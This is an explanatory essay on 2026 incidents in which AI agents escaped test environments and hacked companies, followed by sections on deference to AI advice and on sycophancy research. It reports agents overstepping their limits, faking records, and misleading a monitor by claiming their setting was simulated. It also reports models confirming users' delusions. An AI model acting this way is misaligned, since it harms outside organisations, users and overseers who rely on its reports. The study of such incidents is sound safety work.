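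OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet, which it was forbidden to access. When the agents' activity crashed the service on July 4, the leaders who dealt with the crash didn't understand what the agents had been doing. They had the service rebuilt, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents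 four days later.

Less is known about the other two companies. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What models could do in April and in December

AISI tests whether models can break into simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

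AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

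*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human or AI responding to the attack, and one of Windows' security features was switched off. A set-up mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it didn't prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The models clearly got much better, because their success rate rose from 3 in 10 to 12 in 12 even though Zero Energy was the harder range. However, the two ranges are too different for that change to measure the rate of progress.

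GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face incident to that model. The main model involved was comparable to it in scale. A real break-in therefore didn't require a model that could solve Zero Energy alone, at least when hundreds of agents could pool their discoveries.

Stronger models aren't always more reckless. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The newer model did so only after writing, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's models seem to have become more reckless. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. So far, developers have been better at raising models' ability to do harm than at reliably lowering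 their tendency to do it.

### The public dispute

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power, but that is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI acted. The company admitted that it had missed warnings, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in August.

A more serious objection is that the models did nothing very surprising. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". That is true of how Claude got online, but it doesn't explain why Claude carried on after seeing so much evidence that its targets were real. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, which did break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had called the incidents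 closer to operational failures, but in September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

The best-known protest came from Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, the day before the company published its assessment. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes him saying the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. His posts reached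 more than 100 million people overnight.

The incidents can't confirm Coxon's prediction, which is about future systems. Anthropic's own account gives some support to his complaint about priorities. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task couldn't be done. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model more misaligned. It also says it had little evidence at the time that the exercises helped, so this was partly an honest error. OpenAI's decision to delay training at significant cost counts against Coxon's complaint.

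### Did capability or human error cause the break-ins?

Capability and carelessness both contributed to these break-ins, though the contribution of capability varied. In the earliest of Anthropic's cases, the model took over a machine with a password it found in a file. A much weaker program might have managed that with the same access. The attack on Hugging Face required agents to discover several unknown flaws and combine them over days. Neither break-in required a sinister goal, since the models were trying to pass the tests people had set them and didn't take enough care about how they did it.

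Fixing either the models' behaviour or the human errors would probably have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. More cautious models would also have prevented them. When Anthropic replayed the research model's case and told the model it could give up without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. At OpenAI, either working monitors or models willing to give up might have prevented the breach. The harm required both the models' behaviour and human error, so the incidents can't show which danger is greater.

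These incidents favor the capability account of future risks. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, but its agents still got out. As models get better at finding flaws, precautions that were good enough for one generation may fail with the next, even if the people in charge are just as careful.

The human errors included a wrong setting, a broken command for giving up and a warning that didn't reach the right people. Engineers made mistakes like these long before AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributes the errors to staff losing skills by relying on AI, so the incidents don't support the judgement account's distinctive prediction that such reliance lastingly changes people's judgement.

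Two errors in Anthropic's investigation are closer to examples of AI affecting human judgement. The company first searched its records with an AI agent, which missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. It also accepted Mythos 5's claim to have believed it was in a simulation. Both errors look like automation bias, but they happened after the break-ins, and Anthropic corrected them within weeks.

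An AI monitor was misled in the same way. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. People who leave oversight to such monitors could miss an attack even if their own judgement has not worsened.

### Control lost for a time

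None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. Anthropic's runs ended without a lasting escape. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, the day its security alert went off, and later quarantined the main model's weights. The agents were working to pass a test, which gave them little reason to continue after it ended.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. But Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in about 60% of simulated runs involving ordinary programming work, so the problem isn't confined to models told to hack something.

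In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control. The Hugging Face agents pursued a plan for days and got back in after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, but they were much worse at hiding. The faked records Greenblatt describes were easy to notice, and the agents never managed to alter the original transcripts the investigators examined. Yet people were slow to notice even models that weren't hiding. Anthropic, for example, didn't discover the January break-in until August.

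## A thought experiment about an adviser who is always right

Something went wrong in each of the 2026 break-ins, so they don't provide a test of the claim that losing one's judgement is a harm even if nothing goes wrong afterwards. Testing that claim requires an adviser that never makes mistakes. Nobody has built one, but Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, imagined one in "The Whispering Earring", a very short story he published on his blog as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012).

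### The story

When someone first puts on the earring, it always whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion and starts advising her on her decisions. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have come up with herself. The earring aims only at her happiness, so if she would be happiest doing a half-hearted job and going home to bed, it tells her to do that.

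At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Once it knows the wearer better, it also tells her when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast. Eventually it switches to a language of hisses and clicks that stand for muscle movements, and with practice her muscles respond by reflex, the way people jump at a shout. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. A chronicle of 274 wearers records no one who regretted following the earring's advice.

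A visitor called Kadmi Rachumion then questions the city's priests about the wearers' corpses. They admit that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, has wasted away, and that the parts that handle reflexes have swollen. Kadmi talks to the earring for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to lock it in the deepest part of its treasure vaults.

The story rules out the usual explanations of how AI could harm people. The earring makes no errors, has no hostile aim and doesn't seize power, since people choose to put it on and ignore its warning. If the wearers have still lost something, the loss must be in how they got their good lives. Even Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment covers them only if their value judgements are no longer their own.

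A reader commenting on Alexander's post pointed out that the ruined brains make the earring too easy to reject, and suggested imagining a pair of glasses that make good choices attractive. To the wearer, salad tastes amazing and people pitching bad career moves have annoying voices. She sets a knob between 0, which is ordinary perception, and 1, and makes every decision herself. It is much harder to say what the glasses take away than what the earring does. The glasses are also closer to a real AI assistant, which people can use as much or as little as they like.

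The earring's opening whisper, that the wearer would be better off taking it off, is also odd. The earring is never wrong, so anyone who keeps it on is making a mistake, yet the wearers in the story live better lives than they would have arranged for themselves. One explanation is that people want something the earring can't give them.

### Running one's own life

That something could be the act of running their own lives. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill granted that a man might be guided along a good path without using his own judgement, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. The authorship is only partial because nobody chooses their parents or their first language. On this view, a good life is partly an achievement, and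 the wearers have the results without having achieved them.

People already get results from AI in this way. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude to beat the fastest known computer-assisted run through the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never attempted such a run, yet after a couple of days of prompting he had a world record. He holds the record, but it is less clear what he has accomplished.

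Several of Alexander's readers made a similar point about games. One wrote that he could play better chess by asking a computer for every move, but this would be boring, cheating, or both. A clever enough earring could allow for that by telling a wearer who loves chess to play without help. But if she wants to run her whole life herself, it can only advise her to take it off, which is what it whispers at the start.

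Another reader answered that it doesn't matter who is living such a successful life, as long as somebody is. Alexander responded by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, absorb their goals and then live much the same life, only better. Most people would refuse, but this may be partly because they find the worm disgusting.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* disputes the reading of the story as a warning against handing decisions to Claude, and also suggests that the wearer may not be gone at all. A computer program that gives the same output as an abacus for every input is doing real arithmetic. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, anything that can reproduce a person's behaviour, memories, goals and values must contain a very accurate model of that person, which could be the person in most of the ways that matter.

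The comparison with the abacus is imperfect because the earring chooses better than the wearer would have. It may still be her, since people can become wiser without becoming someone else, but they usually do so by making decisions and living with the results, and their goals change along the way. Even if the earring is still the wearer, the argument doesn't carry over to today's assistants, because a single model that advises a billion people is not an accurate copy of any of them.

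*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, offers a more modest version of the reply, arguing that tools can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as other people search their memory, and Clark and Chalmers say he believed all along that the museum was there. They note that Otto always has the notebook with him, trusts its contents, and wrote the information down because he had once accepted it. An earring meets the first two conditions but not the last, since the wearer has never considered most of what it tells her. An assistant that retrieves her own notes comes much closer to extending her mind than one that tells her what to conclude from them.

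### Practice and the ability to check

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, gives a different reason to worry. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) she argues that machines can erode moral skills just as they eroded craftsmen's skills. She starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by acting justly, much as builders learn by building. People learn whether a friend needs honesty or comfort by misjudging it a few times and seeing how the friend reacts. If a machine handles the situations in which people would practise, they won't develop the skill, however good the machine's decisions are. One of her examples is robots that care for old and sick people, which could spare families exhausting work but also deprive them of a way to learn patience and empathy. Vallor doesn't think this is inevitable, and says technology could also give people more moral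 practice.

Unlike Mill's point, Vallor's is a prediction about what people will be able to do, so evidence could count against it. Researchers have measured lost skill in some professions, including among the clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours, but moral skill is much harder to measure. Her argument also depends on how the adviser works. One of Alexander's readers said the crucial question was whether the earring helps its wearer grow or caps her ability. A good teacher's advice is also better than the pupil's own ideas, but the pupil eventually stops needing it.

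In the story, the wearers never suffer from their lack of practice because the earring never fails. Real advisers do fail, and a person who has lost the skill has nothing to fall back on. Suppose someone gets 90% of her decisions right on her own and 99% with an adviser. Over a thousand decisions, the adviser cuts her mistakes from 100 to 10. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the adviser becomes useless, and that by then she is so out of practice that she gets only half of her decisions right. She can expect about 35 mistakes, compared with about 15 if she had kept up her skill and noticed the failure.

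On these invented figures, she makes more than twice as many mistakes if she becomes dependent as she would if she kept her skill, but still far fewer than she would with no adviser. She would be better off without one only if the chance of it failing were above about 18%. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally. If one of the extra mistakes could start a war, dependence might not be worth it even with a very reliable adviser.

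An adviser's reliability is also hard to measure. If 274 wearers have had no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per wearer, at 95% confidence. Besides, the chronicle's evidence is that wearers felt no regret, and they had been letting the earring run their lives for years. Benjamin Boudreaux, the subject of RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), raises the same difficulty about AI when he asks how people who hand their decisions to machines would know that they were starting to lose their agency. As a partial solution, one of Alexander's readers proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week and taking it off for a month whenever its advice had no plausible rationale. This works only as long as the wearer can still tell what is plausible.

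### When it is right to defer

People sensibly defer to better judges all the time. Raz held that someone has good reason to follow another's directives if doing so helps her act on the reasons she already has better than her own judgement would. The earring passes this test on every question. But Raz also recognised that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Changing the subject of the earring's advice helps to show which matters these are.

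Suppose the adviser only recommends routes. The wearer still chooses where to go, and she soon finds out if the advice is bad because she arrives late or not at all. She may lose her sense of direction. Most people would gladly accept that, though a mountain guide might not. The arguments that the adviser causes harm are all weak in this case.

*Medicine* is harder because a medical recommendation often combines facts with a choice about what matters. An adviser may know that an operation would give a singer three more years of life but ruin her voice. She should defer to it about the three years, but whether they are worth her voice is for her to decide. Even an adviser that predicted her answer perfectly would be taking that decision from her if it never asked. Vallor's worry about practice applies mainly to the singer's doctors, since she never knew how to diagnose anything. Their skill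 is also everyone's main protection if the adviser fails.

If the earring tells her *whom to marry*, it matters much more that she runs her own life. Many people have been happy in marriages their parents arranged, so choosing for oneself can't be necessary for a good marriage. But where couples expect to choose each other, being chosen is part of what each wants, and a husband who learns that his wife was following instructions has a reason to be hurt, even if the instructions were excellent. She also can't check the advice, because she will never know how life with someone else would have gone.

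Alexander's earring gives advice about happiness, but we can also imagine one that is always right about morality. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and simply believes a trustworthy friend who says it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she will struggle to explain it or to work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. She is also a poor judge of whether her friend is still trustworthy, because checking moral advice takes moral judgement, unlike checking a route, which a traveller can do without knowing how to plan one.

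A great advantage of moral deference is that it benefits other people. A bigot who does what a wiser friend tells him will treat his neighbours better than one who insists on thinking for himself, and it is unlikely to matter to them whether he understands why. Anyone who objects to relying on a perfect moral adviser has to say how much mistreatment of other people they would accept for the sake of moral understanding. The objection is much easier to defend when the adviser is imperfect, because there may be nobody left to notice the adviser's mistakes.

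### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether whole societies should defer to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The article also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told The New York Times in February that he wanted AI to take over decisions where lives or safety are at stake. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

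Supporters of handing decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about cars because anyone can count deaths and nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better, but no similar count shows who should pay more tax.

Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts that they are right, but says that even if they were, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for better decisions, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". So he rejects AI as a ruler even when he grants, for the sake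 of argument, that it is the better judge. Mill took the same view of a life guided well by others.

He expects that handing over particular tasks to AI, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, will save many lives. But he would consider limits where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision or causes serious job losses. He adds that people will often prefer to do things themselves, even if AI does them better, to stay engaged in what matters to them.

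Rivals' public statements are not very different from Amodei's. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer means losing all agency and control, AI companies have "a terrible sales pitch". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, points out that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei complained of rivals who repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

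The remaining disagreement is about whether to believe these statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record but thinks that no AI company has a workable alternative. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is to not build superintelligence.

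Mowshowitz's point matters more, because a society could hand over its decisions without any executive wanting it to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay in which he speaks only for himself. If a company's AI systems do nearly everything better than people, and human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. They would hand over one task at a time, so Amodei's distinction between tasks and government might not hold for long.

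Alexander himself took the other side in *Against Against Handover* (2026), arguing that putting well-aligned AI systems in charge might serve people's interests. He sees the state as a way to help individuals achieve their own goals, so if robot legislators keep order and coordinate people better than human ones, there is no more reason to object to them than to robot rubbish collectors. He also warns that a government with AI workers and soldiers would no longer need anyone's cooperation, so a few powerful people could take over. He therefore thinks those who call for "human control" need to explain which humans they mean.

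This is less of a reversal than it looks. The earring makes its wearer's private decisions, whereas an AI government could in principle leave those to her. A single voter already has little say over national policy, so she gives up less of her own decision-making when an AI sets it. But a city that regrets the earring can lock it in a vault, while a country that has handed its army and courts to an AI may not be able to take them back. The country would therefore need to be far surer than any wearer that its adviser is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts that anyone could establish that the adviser is good, and asks what part most people's consent would play.

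### Who answers for the decision

Pope Leo XIV approached the question through responsibility. The Vatican (2026) said in July that his encyclical on AI, published in May, was partly a response to "the loss of human agency in critical areas". On October 30 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He argued that granting AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who are harmed to face "a faceless entity". He said some decisions should never be left to machines and called for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" wherever someone's life or liberty is at stake or force may be used.

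This argument holds regardless of who makes better decisions. Even a very good judge sends some innocent people to prison, and they are entitled to an explanation from someone who can be held to account. The Pope wants people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to obtain remedies for harm. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he thinks the ethical principles are already known but the international institutions to put them into practice are missing.

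Dean Ball has said that the future of AI is not predetermined. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that many people in the industry accept a future run by machines because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

The Pope's requirement that oversight be informed may be the hardest of his requirements to meet. A law can require an official to sign every decision to detain someone, and the signature will show whom to blame. But if the official has approved a machine's recommendations for ten years and can no longer tell good ones from bad, nobody can explain to the detainee why he is being held.

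## What 1.5 million conversations show about AI advice

Alexander's earring gives advice that is good for its wearer, whether or not she likes it. Nobody knows how to measure directly what is good for a user, so developers train real assistants partly on which answers people like. An assistant that learns to please its users could distort their judgement without any aim of its own. By 2026 researchers had studied this in experiments and in a week of real conversations with Claude.

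### How approval becomes a training target

To train an assistant on people's preferences, a developer shows raters pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. A second model, called a preference model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score, r. The scores are meant to predict the raters' choices through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

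Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A half-point lead raises an answer's chance to 62%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

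Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so answers that agree score half a point higher. If β is 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the assistant then agrees 65% of the time. If raters had preferred corrections by the same half point, the same training would have cut agreement to about 3%.

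Preference training therefore exaggerates whatever preferences raters have. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined raters' choices in data that Anthropic collected to make its models more helpful. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that raters would choose an answer, though they also favoured truthful answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested several public preference models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on about 30–40% of the questions. They then had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As their analysis predicts, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the rest. They suggest that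 raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake.

More recent evidence suggests a weaker and less consistent preference for validating answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and validating answers were often preferred by the widest margins where the user deserved agreement.

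Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of half a point would bring agreement back to 20%. The developer has to know that the belief is false, which is feasible for questions about history or arithmetic, but not for a quarrel between spouses when the assistant has heard only one side.

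Sycophancy of this kind is a mild form of misalignment, because developers have rewarded approval as a proxy for good advice. The capability and judgement accounts overlap here, since a fault in how the developer trained the system harms the user's judgement.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

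The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI already rewarded its models for other things, such as being correct and safe. It believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

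Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement. It sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval is a poor way to detect flattery because people like being flattered.

OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a launch. It says these mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and that it checked its most advanced models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These are dangers of capability. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it was not grounds for blocking a release. The company promised to change this.

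The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few harms to human judgement are so easy to reverse, but the company noticed this one because the change was large and sudden. An update half as flattering might have done just as well in the trial and provoked few complaints.

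### How flattering advice affects quarrels

OpenAI's accounts don't show whether the flattery changed how anyone behaved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this with advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did.

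They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster every time, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

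The 51% figure exaggerates the difference between models and people, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that the forum had condemned, which set the human figure at zero. A poster's own friends might well have been kinder than the forum.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such approval in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had set up either to approve or to disapprove.

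People who received approval were less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 10% lower in the one with real conflicts. Their belief that they were in the right was 62%, 43% and 25% stronger in the same three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

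The 10% drop is about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is modest but came from a single conversation. Participants also rated the approving replies as better, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described the model as objective or fair. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

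In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. These participants trusted the reply more, but its effect on their judgement was the same. Approval from a friend who always takes one's side would presumably do the same damage. The main difference is that an AI assistant is available at any hour to anyone who wants a second opinion.

All three experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because they found that people often took them as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. That would also be an effect on judgement, and often a good one. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted.

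### How Anthropic searched real conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often people get harmful advice in ordinary use. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 1,499,397 Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma, who led the study at Anthropic, has since resigned with a public letter.

They distinguished three kinds of distortion, which match the three ways AI could mislead the woman deciding about the forest. *Reality distortion* affects a user's beliefs, *value judgement distortion* affects what the user considers right or important, and *action distortion* affects what the user does.

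Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare it to the position of a patient whose doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more about the illness. The patient could easily be harmed, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves. For value judgements and actions, the potential depends largely on how much the user hands over to the AI, even if the advice is good, so all the long-term wearers of Alexander's earring would count as severe cases.

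Each conversation received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The potential for reality distortion was mild if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Value judgement distortion was mild when a user occasionally asked Claude's opinion on a moral question, and severe when they systematically left moral judgements to it. Action distortion was severe when a user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

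AI models did the rating, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these using written guidelines. The researchers then had models group similar cases and summarise each group without identifying anyone.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four related factors such as dependence on the AI. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of these 350 ratings and were within one level in 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

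This is reasonable agreement for categories that are hard to define, but 50 conversations are too few to check ratings of something very rare. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it gave that rating by mistake to only 0.7% of the conversations that Haiku passed to it, about 770 of the 1,140 would be errors, and a test on 50 conversations would probably not reveal this. Any severe cases that Haiku discarded would make the estimate too low. Opus may also have been lenient about habits it shared with the other Claude models whose advice it was rating. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rates are not precise.

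### How often distortion occurred

The table combines figures from the study with some from Anthropic's summary. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| What was at risk | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
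| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which came up in roughly 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks Claude about her marriage or someone who only uses it to write code.

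In some of the worst cases of reality distortion, users described being stalked or spied on, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences as proof. It rarely made up facts. More often it agreed with something the user already suspected, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. Some users asked Claude for moral judgments of their partners and relatives, and it told them these people were toxic or narcissistic. Others had it write messages to people they were dating, and it sometimes told them to wait three or four hours before sending them.

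Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough. Even a perfectly honest assistant could end up making someone's decisions if she kept asking it to. This evidence fits the judgement account better than the evidence of flattery does, because it doesn't depend on the advice being bad.

Researchers could identify actual harm only from signs in the conversation itself. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later came back regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of this second group still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

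Sharma and colleagues detected no harm to value judgements, which is weak evidence that there was none. A user who has adopted an assistant's values in place of her own has little reason to complain, since the advice looks good by her new standards. The researchers also found no clear example of such harm with which to test their classifier.

### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues calculate what their rates would mean for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

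100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, and every chatbot had Claude's rates, 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. About 48,000 would show signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs, and 18,000 would show signs of distorted actions. The researchers consider 100 million a conservative figure because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users.

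It also counts conversations rather than people. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million such conversations a year, which could involve 28 million people once each or the same 76,000 people every day. In the first case, AI would be slightly affecting the judgement of a large part of the public, which is what the judgement account is mostly about. In the second, it would be seriously harming a small group, and help for them from doctors and families would be needed more than new national policies for schools and ministries.

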